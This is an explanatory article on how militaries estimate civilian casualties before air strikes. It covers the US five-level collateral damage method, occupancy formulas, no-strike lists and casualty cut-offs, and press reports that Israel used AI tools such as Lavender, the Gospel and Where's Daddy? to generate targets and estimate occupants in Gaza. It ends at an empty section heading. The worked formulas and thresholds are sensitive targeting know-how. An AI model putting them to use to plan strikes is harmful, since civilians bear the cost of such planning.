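# Automated target lists and automated civilian casualty estimates in high-speed air campaigns

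## How do militaries estimate civilian deaths before a strike?

Armed forces that plan air strikes in advance keep a target list, a record of the people, buildings or objects they have proposed or approved for attack. Before a strike, their staffs may prepare a casualty estimate, the number of civilians they expect the strike to kill or injure. The estimate helps a commander decide whether to attack, with which weapon and when, and whether someone more senior has to approve. For decades people did most of this work with satellite photographs, databases and reference tables. Some militaries now use software to speed up parts of both tasks. Press accounts from 2023 describe Israel doing so in Gaza. US forces were using targeting software when they went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the day a US missile hit a school in the town of Minab.

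The fullest public description of that procedure is a US instruction numbered 3160.01B, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). The Pentagon first restricted it to official users and later released it. Newer editions exist, and an August 2026 course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites one dated 31 July 2024, so some details below may have changed. Other countries have their own methods. The French forces' joint doctrine center, CICDE (2014), presents its version as an aid to decisions rather than a set of restrictions.

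### One strike from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, US planners want to destroy a two-story building that an enemy militia uses as its district headquarters. An apartment block and a school stand nearby.

The Joint Targeting School, which trains US targeting staff, teaches targeting as a cycle that starts with the commander's objectives, then moves to developing targets, analyzing weapons and making the decision. A building enters the cycle when an intelligence analyst nominates it and opens an electronic folder with its coordinates, outline and function, and the case for hitting it. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* reports that the folder cannot move forward without at least a minimal entry on collateral damage, the military term for unintended harm to civilians and their property.

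The next step is target vetting, which checks that the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate and current, for example that a building is a militia headquarters now. According to Popular Science, the agencies that do this include the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In target validation, the commander's staff and lawyers ask whether striking the building serves the commander's aims and whether the law and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may shoot) allow it. A correctly identified headquarters can fail validation because destroying it would achieve nothing. If vetting misses an error in the intelligence, a target can pass validation because it wrongly appears lawful and valuable.

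After a target is validated, the staff list it and then rank it against others, according to the Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology*. The target may then stay on the list for a long time. Former military leaders told Reed Albergotti that the United States had spent decades building its target list for conflicts like the one with Iran (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026).

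A specialist called a weaponeer then picks a munition, a fuze and an aim point. A second specialist, the collateral damage analyst, estimates the damage that choice would do to the surroundings. Analysts train in a five-day course of about 40 hours, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus, and then need certification at their unit. If the expected damage looks too high, the two specialists revise the plan together. They can try a smaller bomb, delay the fuze so the bomb bursts inside the building, shift the aim point, or have the aircraft approach from another direction.

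The package goes to a commander with authority to approve it, who weighs the expected civilian harm against the expected military gain (a legal test covered in a later section). In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, Albergotti writes, human reviewers look over the targets again and can flag anything odd for closer image analysis. Staff must also check the target against the latest list of protected sites. After the strike, analysts assess the harm it did. Estimates improve only if someone compares these results with the predictions. Defense Daily has carried a proposal to recalibrate the US model wherever its estimates are systematically too high or too low.

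Many strikes get a less thorough estimate than this. When a target appears suddenly, a forward observer or the aircrew may estimate the collateral damage verbally. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that creates more risk.

### The no-strike list

Each US regional command keeps a no-strike list as well as a target list. The entries are in the Modernized Integrated Database, the military's central store of records on foreign facilities, which gives every facility a code for its function. Code 49610, for instance, covers non-military grammar, secondary and high schools. Staff can produce a first draft of the no-strike list by querying the database for a set of these codes, but the query will miss a school that is recorded as a barracks.

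The most sensitive category includes schools, hospitals, places of worship, refugee camps and embassies. A second category covers homes, markets, power stations and similar sites. If a protected building is inside a military base, the Joint Chiefs want it outlined and coded as a separate facility, and they tell analysts to assume it is civilian unless someone confirms otherwise.

How well a no-strike list works depends on upkeep. Commands are supposed to review the list routinely, and anyone who learns of a protected site is supposed to report it. The Joint Chiefs recommend, but do not require, periodic reviews of whether a site that lost its protection because an enemy used it should still be labeled military. The Associated Press' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike* quotes Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection center from 2024. Bryant recalled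 that colleagues knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after staff cuts. This is one former official's account, but he was in a position to know.

### Five levels, and only the last one counts people

The US method has five levels of analysis. For each weapon, military engineers publish a collateral effects radius, which combines how far the weapon's effects reach with how far it is likely to miss. The analyst marks that distance around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can usually stop. Otherwise, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where a narrower choice of weapons usually gives a smaller radius.

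| Level | What the analyst assumes about the weapon | What the analyst tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Whether civilian objects lie inside the widest radius |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon of a broad type | The same, with a radius for guided weapons |
| 3 | A particular warhead, fuze and means of delivery | The same, with a radius for that combination |
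| 4 | A particular warhead, normally set to burst inside the target or underground | Whether blast would damage nearby civilian structures |
| 5 | The weapon settled on in the earlier levels | How many civilians the strike would kill or injure |

The radii for the first three levels are the distances at which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of a serious wound. Level 4 is based on damage to buildings instead, with a threshold of less than 1 percent structural damage, on the assumption that civilians are indoors and would be hurt by a collapsing structure.

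An analyst can clear a strike at Levels 1 to 4 without estimating how many people are nearby. A "low" result at these levels means that the analyst knows of no civilian object within the radius. Some targets must go to Level 5 regardless, including sites that could release toxic chemicals, sites where the enemy holds human shields, and "dual-use" targets, which serve both military and civilian purposes.

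### Turning floor area into people

At Level 5, the analyst needs an estimate of how many people will be in each affected building when the bomb falls. Satellite images can't show how many people are inside, so the estimate is based on the building's function and floor area. Tables list the number of people per 1,000 square feet for around thirty kinds of place, from slum housing to warehouses, with separate columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research center, produces the tables for particular countries and regions, but the released instruction contains only a blank table.

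For each building the analyst multiplies three things:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is the share of people in the affected area whom the strike would kill or injure, and it takes only two values. For an ordinary building near a strike with a guided, delay-fuzed bomb, the factor is 1.0 if any part of the building lies within the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if the building extends only into the outer half. The formula does not separate deaths from injuries.

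All the figures in the militia headquarters example are invented, including the densities. The apartment block measures 60 by 40 feet and has three floors, for a total of 7,200 square feet, half of it within the radius. The school measures 100 by 50 feet and has two floors, for a total of 10,000 square feet, a fifth of it within the radius. Only the outer half of the radius reaches either building, so the factor is 0.25 for both.

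| Building | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft, day / night | Estimate, day | Estimate, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment block | 3,600 | 3 / 8 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| School | 2,000 | 20 / 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Total, rounded up | | | 13 | 8 |

If the operation's limit were 10, the analyst would mark the target "night attack only". But if the database wrongly listed the school as a warehouse, with one person per 1,000 square feet by day, the school's contribution would drop from 10 to 0.5 and the daytime total would fall to 4. The restriction would then no longer apply, even though the arithmetic was correct.

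The table omits the headquarters itself by design. When a target is dual-use, analysts count everyone in the affected part as a civilian casualty unless they have more specific intelligence. At any target, they also count known human shields, except those judged to be there by choice. But if a building is recorded as purely military and no intelligence indicates human shields, the formula adds no casualties for the people inside, even if some are civilians.

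Analysts may replace the tables with better information, such as "pattern of life" data, which are observations of who comes and goes and when. The Joint Chiefs tell them to prefer a ground commander's more precise figure where there is one. Such a figure is valid only while the observation continues.

### What the method leaves out

The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the estimate assumes the weapon works as designed and leaves out people whose presence nobody could predict, such as passing drivers and pedestrians. It also excludes secondary explosions, so if the militia keeps ammunition in its basement, the blast could reach well past the radius the analyst drew. Analysts must never present the result as a precise casualty count.

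The occupancy tables use standard maximum densities and the engineers round the radii up, which both tend to raise the estimate. Leaving out passers-by and secondary explosions tends to lower it, so it is hard to tell whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

The estimate also leaves out the risk that the target has been misidentified. The first of the method's five basic questions is whether someone has positively identified the target, and the process stops unless the answer is yes. But the collateral damage analyst only confirms that the identification has been made. The 2015 edition reworded the question to make clear that identifying the target is mainly other people's job. According to a footnote in that edition, which cites operational feedback, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

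To guard against outdated information, commands should use imagery no more than 90 days old for the estimate, or 180 days if a commander grants a waiver because nothing suggests the area has changed. According to another footnote, this rule sets no standard for updating the intelligence database. An analyst can therefore follow it and still rely on a database entry that was once true but that nobody has updated.

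### Casualty cut-offs

The limit of 10 in the example is a casualty cutoff. A strike expected to cause more civilian casualties than the cutoff needs higher approval or may not go ahead. The 2015 instruction calls this limit the noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value. The defense secretary or the president sets it for a particular operation, and if neither does, the regional commander may. When every available estimate exceeds the cutoff, the defense secretary or the president decides, unless they have delegated the decision.

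A cut-off for expected civilian deaths is a policy choice. A strike below it can still be unlawful if the expected harm is excessive for what the strike would achieve, and exceeding it doesn't necessarily make a strike unlawful. The cut-off could also be flexible in practice. Defense Daily describes Lloyd Austin, the general who later became defense secretary, as willing to give leeway to field commanders who wanted to strike but were constrained by the cut-off.

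Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, after using it in Iraq and Syria. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also issued a new edition of the main US targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), that year. It is unclear whether the 2024 edition of the collateral damage instruction restores the cut-off. Dropping the term from doctrine would not by itself stop a commander from setting one, because the figure always belonged in an operation's own rules of engagement.

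Sarah Holewinski, a former human rights adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the cut-off to Defense Daily, saying it forces leaders to discuss how much civilian harm they will accept before they enter a theater. The Pentagon says its estimation process is rigorous and that it updates the method with data from past strikes. These positions are compatible, because even with a rigorous estimate, someone still has to decide how many expected civilian deaths are too many. The opposing concern is that staff come to treat any estimate below the cut-off as permission to strike.

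### When software takes over the steps

Militaries have long used computers to help with the estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) named two authorized programs for it. The calculation is simple, and the 2015 edition describes a method that works with or without automation. Software that proposes targets is more recent. The US Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, can suggest targets, help rank ways of striking them and recommend munitions. Albergotti reports that it cuts hours or days of planning to minutes and that people still approve the strikes.

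In a linked pipeline, the output of target-generating software feeds an automated casualty estimate, with little human work in between. The clearest reported example is Israeli. *Israel's Targeting AI*, a commentary from the London defense think tank RUSI, describes media claims that one system delivers targets together with likely civilian casualties and leaves the analyst only to confirm them. Its author, Noah Sylvia, doubts that any army would trust a machine that much.

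When an automated target list feeds an automated casualty estimate, the main loss is human examination of the target and its surroundings. In the manual process, the analyst who nominates a building studies it and decides what it is, and people in other agencies vet that judgment. Later, the collateral damage analyst outlines the target on an image and searches the area around it for civilian objects, including any missing from the no-strike list. If time allows, a trained imagery analyst decides what the doubtful structures are and whether anyone could live in them. Each of these people has a chance to notice signs of civilians, such as a playground, even though none of them sets out to audit the others.

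A program can produce an estimate without this human examination. It can take the building's function from the database, draw the radius, look up the recorded protected sites and multiply. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 2015 that automated tools give valid results only if the no-strike sites are accurately plotted. A military could also keep every human check and automate only the arithmetic, or add a check that no person had time for by having software compare old and new images. Whether a pipeline is linked in the sense used here depends on how much of the examination remains between the target list and the casualty estimate, which could differ between two militaries using the same software.

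All of this is decision-support software, which makes recommendations while a person orders the attack. An autonomous weapon, as the term is usually used, selects and attacks targets on its own once it is switched on. The distinction matters for law and blame, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because a person can approve a recommendation without examining it. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Albergotti there will be a risk of relying too much on machine outputs and "short-circuiting critical human review."

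## What was reported when Israel automated both steps in Gaza?

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Israel responded with air strikes at a much higher tempo (the number of targets proposed, approved and struck in a given time) than in its earlier campaigns in Gaza. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said they had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014, they struck an average of at most 122 a day, based on totals in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*.

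That article, from November 2023, is one of two investigations that supply much of the public evidence on how the IDF found so many targets. +972 Magazine produced both with its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. For the first, reporters spoke to seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. The second, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), draws on interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. The IDF rejects much of their account.

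### A wider definition of a target

Abraham's sources said that before the war the army used the term "human target" only for senior operatives, whom it was prepared to kill at home even with civilians around. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was senior, find out where he lived and then establish when he was home. Staff could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior members and did not know who many of them were.

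Politicians wanted more targets too. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells a story from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told the cabinet that the army had hit 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. This is a secondhand account in an opinion piece, but it fits what the officers said about their work. One senior officer, called B., recalled superiors shouting at the staff to bring more targets.

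### How Lavender scored people

According to the officers, software called Lavender filled the gap. It used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software identified features these people shared, then searched for the same features in everyone else.

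A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a machine of this type without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. Many civilians also do these things, particularly in a war. The officers told Abraham that Lavender had flagged police and civil defense workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using an operative's former phone.

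The training data may have added to Lavender's errors. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If a civil defense worker is labeled as a militant in the training data, the software will give high ratings to people with similar phone habits.

At first Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the software's lists without looking at the raw intelligence behind each name. At its peak, four of the sources said, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. The list kept changing, so the 90 percent figure applies only to the version that staff sampled.

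### What happened when the threshold dropped

Lavender ranked people, so someone had to choose the score at which a person became a potential target. B. told Abraham that on days when too few people scored high enough, the army attacked at a lower threshold. The number of potential targets, reported as 37,000, rose and fell with the threshold.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people score 90 or more, and 9,000 of them are fighters. Another 10,000 score between 80 and 89, and 5,000 of them are fighters. If the army lowers the threshold from 90 to 80, the list doubles, the share of fighters on it falls from 90 to 70 percent, and the number of people wrongly listed rises from 1,000 to 6,000. The software works as before, and an officer who gets a name without its score cannot tell that the list has become less reliable.

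B. also said that the army at times defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, and that Lavender then produced civil defense staff and police officers, on whom B. thought it a shame to waste bombs. Broadening the definition changes what counts as a correct match, whereas lowering the threshold admits people who look less like the examples. With a broader definition, a sample could still come out 90 percent "accurate" while containing more people who never fought. None of the officers mentions a new sample check after either change.

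The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) later reported that target officers apparently accepted a probability of 80 percent. This seems to be the confidence officers needed before acting on one name, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the 90 percent result.

### Twenty seconds and one question

B. said that once Lavender had marked someone, an officer spent about 20 seconds on the case and handled dozens of cases a day. The officer checked only that the target was male, which could be done by listening to the person's voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's name on the list probably meant a mistake. B. said the officer contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval." If so, this was rubber-stamp approval, meaning formal approval without any check, other than of the target's sex, that could have led to refusal.

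The check could reveal that an operative's wife had his phone, but not that his son or brother did. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved men who had been handed a target's phone.

The 20-second figure, among the most quoted from Gaza, comes from one officer describing his own work on junior suspects. Other sources supported the wider point that the male-or-female check was the only one required before the army bombed a junior suspect's house. Two of them defended the practice. One told Abraham that a junior militant did not justify an intelligence officer's time and that the army had to live with the margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious, since grieving soldiers make bad judgments too, but it supports using the software to rank suspects more than it supports dropping the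 examination afterward.

### The Gospel and the buildings

While Lavender marked people, a separate system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other structures as targets. The evidence for the Gospel is firmer because the IDF has promoted it in public. On 2 November 2023 the IDF's spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace." Earlier that year Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had said that a machine of this kind generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 Gaza war, whereas the army had once produced about 50 a year. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the military's claim that the Gospel also reduced civilian casualties.

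Staff in the unit that prepared these targets described the work less favorably to +972 Magazine. One said they followed a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former officer said a person would look over each target before an attack but would not need to spend long on it.

Five sources said that the file on a private home already contained the number of civilians an attack was likely to kill. Commanders then issued a general directive such as "Collateral Damage 5," which authorized strikes on every target whose file showed five or fewer. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that striking a home marked 5 used to require a further reason, such as a senior commander living there. With many files already finished, a commander who raised the directive from 5 to 10 would authorize another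 batch of strikes without anyone reopening the files.

A third program, Fire Factory, is used after people have approved the targets. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that it calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. It can increase the pace of strikes without affecting who is on the list.

### Waiting for the target to come home

Lavender produced a list of people, but the air force also needed to know where to bomb. The officers told Abraham that the army preferred to hit junior suspects at home because homes were easier to find. Surveillance systems could link almost anyone in Gaza to a family house. Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, then followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home.

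No source describes a single program that handled every step from Lavender's score to the strike. One source said staff copied names from the target lists and pasted them into the tracker. Another said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracker on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and he later considered this a serious decision for someone at his level. So people moved the output from one program to the next without examining it.

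The alerts could also be out of date by the time of a strike. One source recalled that the software had placed a man at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family home that turned out not to contain the target.

Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs against junior suspects, to save the more expensive guided ones. An unguided bomb usually brought down the whole house. If everyone inside is likely to die, the casualty estimate is roughly the number of people in the building. It therefore depended heavily on the occupancy estimate, the number of people thought to be there at the time of the strike.

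### Counting the people inside

In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying how many people were in a house and entered the figure in the target file. According to +972 Magazine's sources, before destroying a high-rise, the army phoned the residents, fired warning missiles and watched drone footage to confirm that they were leaving, which took two or three hours.

After 7 October, Abraham's sources said, the army largely gave up this verification in favor of a calculation. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, a legal analysis, sets out the method. The IDF splits Gaza into 620 sectors of several city blocks apiece. For each one, software works out from cell tower signals how many phones are active and compares phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels, which gives the share of residents who seem to have stayed. Officers then assume that every building in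 the sector has emptied at the same rate:

occupancy estimate = prewar residents of the building × share of the sector's residents thought to remain

The estimate started with the number of people who normally lived in a house, based on the building's size and a list of its residents. If half the neighborhood appeared to have left, a house that normally held ten people counted as holding five.

The New York Times published its own investigation in December 2024. According to Israel Hayom's (2024) summary of it, the IDF used up its database of vetted targets, switched to a new AI system for finding more, and replaced detailed surveillance with statistical models based on phone use. The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped select or vet targets, according to Country News. Abraham's six sources gave a matching account of the occupancy method. Because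 the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell whether some of them spoke to both Abraham and the Times.

The model's estimates were not always whole numbers of people. One of the officers told Abraham that the model "was not connected to reality," because the people listed at an address before the war were not the people in the house during it. The army once bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there together.

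Such errors can occur even when the phone data are right. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that 20 houses each held ten people before the war and that half of the 200 residents have left. The model gives five people per house. But frightened people gather, and if the remaining 100 are sheltering in five of the houses, each of those holds 20 people and the other 15 are empty. The model then has the right total for the neighborhood but the wrong figure for every house. Because its estimate of five is below a limit of 15 civilian deaths, the army could approve a strike on any of the houses, including those holding 20 people.

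The phone data could also miss people who were still at home when the power or the network failed, which happened often. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found online what looked like operational data from the monitoring system, and the population figures in that data matched a ten-year-old census.

Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha confirmed part of this on the record, telling the New York Times in October 2023 that the phone-based system was not perfect but "gives you the information you need to make a decision." He was talking about monitoring the evacuation of northern Gaza, which is also the use that Human Rights Watch (2024) describes. Only the anonymous sources say the army used such figures to estimate deaths in individual houses.

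The sources also differ on how well the army knew how many civilians were in a building. In November 2023 one of them told +972 Magazine that "we know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." Five months later others called the numbers unreal, and B. said that in the first week staff didn't really count people at all. These statements may be less contradictory than they sound, because an officer could read a definite number in a file and trust it without knowing how it was produced. A separate investigation published by the NZ Herald, based on more than a dozen interviews, describes software that estimated the number of civilians from drone footage as well as phone signals. If that is right, at least some estimates drew on visual evidence.

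Checks after the strikes could have shown how accurate the estimates were. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to phone calls between relatives to learn whether the target had died and how many others had been killed. Abraham's sources said the army stopped doing this for junior suspects to save time. Just Security notes that senior officers had received warnings about the model from inside the IDF and from American counterparts, but the IDF rarely tried to count the civilians a strike had killed, so its officers could not measure how far off the estimates were.

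### Comparing the estimate with the cut-off

The last step was to compare the estimate with the casualty cut-off. One officer told Abraham that the cut-off for junior suspects in the first weeks of the war was 20 civilians, and another said it was 15. B. said the number was 15 in the first week, dropped to five, and then rose again. When it was five, he said, the army often couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was home.

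The army several times approved strikes on senior commanders that it expected to kill more than 100 civilians. The Times reported similar figures, and reported that the limit on expected civilian deaths rose from between zero and five before the war to 20. The American general Peter Gersten has said that in the campaign against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria, a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command, and that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

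The officers objected to how the limit was applied as well as to its size. They said it applied to all junior suspects alike, without anyone weighing what a particular man's death would achieve against the people who would die with him. A fixed limit also saved time. One program had supplied the name, another the moment he came home and a third the estimated number of people around him, so the remaining step was to check whether that estimate was below the limit. If the officers are right, the programs were linked, and an error in the name or the address could pass straight into the estimate.

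It is unclear how many strikes went through all of these steps, because the officers disagree about dates. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. But the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, when, by E.'s account, the bombing was ending. Another source said the tracking systems did not include everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. A., who served in a target operation room, said the high limit was in force for most of his time there. These accounts cannot all be correct, perhaps because the officers worked in different units or remembered a chaotic period differently.

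### What the IDF denies

The IDF responded to the first reports in April 2024, including in a reply to the Guardian. In June, the IDF (2024) published a longer statement on its website, which it last updated on 19 October 2026. The table lists the claims alongside the IDF's replies. The officers cited in it are those who spoke to Abraham, unless another source is given.

| Reported claim | Who made it | The IDF's reply |
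|---|---|---|
| The Gospel generates targets almost automatically | Current and former intelligence staff, to +972 Magazine | It suggests objects for an analyst to research, and no one may identify a target from its suggestion alone |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four officers | Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and being in it does not make a person a target |
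| Officers checked only that the target was male, in about 20 seconds | Several officers for the check, one for the 20 seconds | An analyst must examine each target independently, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve it |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for any junior fighter | Two officers; the New York Times also reported 20 | Procedures require an individual assessment of every strike, never one by category |
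| Software estimated the occupants and nobody checked the result | Several officers; the New York Times reported the same method | The IDF uses a variety of methods and intelligence to get the most accurate assessment possible |
| The army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects | Three officers | Such bombs are standard, aircraft systems make them precise, and the clear majority of munitions used are guided |

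Many of these replies describe what IDF procedures require, whereas the officers describe what they did, so both accounts could be true. An analyst could be required to verify every target and still spend little time on each, and a clear majority of bombs could be guided even if unguided ones were used on junior suspects. The IDF does not address the 90 percent sample, the 20 seconds or the phone-based calculation in either document.

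The IDF told the Guardian that it uses no artificial intelligence system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist." But Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which "Colonel Yoav," who headed Unit 8200's data science and AI center, describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and says "we rank the results and determine the threshold." He said the army had used it in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. A recording of an officer describing his own unit's work is better evidence than an anonymous account, and this one is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial. He also said that people make the final decisions, so the lecture doesn't show that anyone skipped the verification.

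### Analysts who thought the reports went too far

Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, argue that tools like Lavender and the Gospel serve only "a very preliminary" part of the process. They say legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room." *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) weighs their account against the press reports. An intelligence officer who spent 20 seconds on a name might know little about what happened to it later, which is a fair reason for caution about B.'s figure. It is a weaker objection to the press account as a whole, because A. and B. both said they had served in a target operation room, and A. described blanket permission to kill up to 20 civilians with any Hamas fighter.

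After the first reports on the Gospel, RUSI analyst Noah Sylvia was skeptical, reasoning that commanders would want several people to cross-check a target before striking it, which would use up much of the time the software saved. According to RUSI's first commentary, it was more likely that software found patterns in the data and people created the actual target. This was an inference from how a careful army would behave. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written after the Lavender reports, Sylvia acknowledged that those reports challenged many earlier assumptions and concluded that Israel had used these tools more for speed than for accuracy.

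*Debunking the Genocide Allegations* (Orbach, Boxman and colleagues, 2025) rejects the broader charge that Israel's air force bombed Gaza indiscriminately. Its argument is mainly about the pattern of deaths, which does not show how officers approved a particular strike.

### What has changed since

The IDF acknowledged to the New York Times in December 2024 that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods, The Forward reported. It did not acknowledge the reported limit of 20, or that anyone had applied it without weighing each case.

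According to Abraham's sources, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes by April 2024, partly because of American pressure. Most homes in Gaza were damaged or destroyed by then, which made software for locating people at home less useful. The practice seems to have returned in some form in 2025. +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* quotes two intelligence sources who said that most people targeted since Israel ended a ceasefire that March were low-level or had no rank.

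The same two sources said the army was still estimating occupancy from phone use. In its evacuation tables, the army marked an area "green" when it calculated that no more than 20 percent of the population remained. In May 2025, the part of Khan Younis where one of the sources was working was marked green, although it was plainly full of people. At 20 percent, a house with ten prewar residents counts as holding two, and a building with 100 listed residents would count as holding 20, which is within the highest limit reported for the first weeks of the war.

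That month a strike in Khan Younis hit the home of a doctor, Alaa al-Najjar, killing nine of her ten children and fatally wounding her husband. The army said afterward that it had targeted suspects and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. It is unknown whether the phone-based estimate played any part in that strike. +972 Magazine also learned that the bombing of a school killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were there. This is a rare comparison of an estimate with a result, but one strike is not enough to tell how far off the estimates usually were. The IDF had not replied to the magazine's questions when the article appeared.

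In 2026 the debate turned toward law and responsibility. Kurz (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found Lavender in violation of international humanitarian law. In January, Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a death toll of around 70,000, after disputing Gaza's figures throughout the fighting, but that total can't be used to separate the effect of the software from that of the orders. In its October update, the IDF still calls it "completely false" that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike targets unlawfully.

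## How can one error spoil both the target and the casualty estimate?

Civilians die in air strikes in two main ways. Either the attacker hits a valid target and kills civilians nearby, or the target itself is a mistake. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, drew this distinction in August 2018, according to *Larry Lewis*, a profile page from the US research organization CNA. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) makes the same distinction, drawing on several thousand real incidents and sorting them into three types of collateral damage and two types of misidentification.

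Vetting and validation are meant to prevent attacks on the wrong target, and the casualty estimate is meant to limit the harm around the right one. Often the two steps can't fail separately, and then a commander has no good reason to feel doubly sure of a target that has passed both. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, a legal article on international humanitarian law (the law of war), warns that weak analysis can distort the identification of a target, the weighing of civilian harm and the warnings to civilians.

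### One wrong record, several matching answers

Suppose, as an illustration, that a school has 10,000 square feet of floor space and holds 20 people per 1,000 square feet during the day, or 200 in all. The military's database lists it as a barracks. Perhaps it was one years ago, which would make the entry a stale record: once true, but not updated since the facts changed. (The next section covers the school in Minab, where outdated data was the likely cause.)

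An analyst's search for enemy military buildings returns the school, and a search for no-strike sites misses it. The software then assumes the building holds soldiers, whom the casualty formula does not count. The file therefore shows a military building with no protected status and no civilians inside. If that one entry had been correct, the file would have shown a protected site with 200 people inside, most of them children.

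A reviewer who compares the parts of this file will find that they agree, because they all come from the same entry. An error in that entry is a shared-cause error, one fault that makes several checks fail together, and it is hard to find by looking for inconsistencies. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the same limit in language models. If a model outputs both a claim and its opposite, a checker can tell that one is wrong, but not which. But when models share an internally consistent error, there is no contradiction to detect.

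The wrong entry can even move the strike to a worse time. If the school stood next to the apartment block from the earlier example, where the estimate was about three casualties by day and eight by night, an analyst working with a cut-off of five casualties would mark the target "day attack only." The bomb would then fall while the children were in class.

The same error can spoil both without any software. In March 2017, US forces bombed several Islamic State targets in Tabqa, Syria, and killed at least ten civilians. The military's review of the case is among more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of civilian casualty reports that Khan (2021) obtained for the New York Times. The intelligence on each of two supposed headquarters came from a single report that was months old. Staff had removed one of the buildings from a restricted list because they judged that only the Islamic State used it,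 although a warning in the file described the evidence for this as "insufficient." That weak judgment also implied that there were no civilians inside to count, so it affected both the building's legal protection and its expected occupants. The analysts had only one minute of video to test it.

A linked pipeline leaves fewer people who could notice such a mistake. In Gaza, if the officers' accounts are right, the army used phone data to rate suspects, find their homes and count the people in the neighborhood. If a militant had given his phone to his brother, the data could put the brother on the target list and lead the air force to the brother's house. The software would then estimate how many people were in that house, and its figure might be quite accurate even though the army had no reason to bomb the house.

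### What a second check is worth

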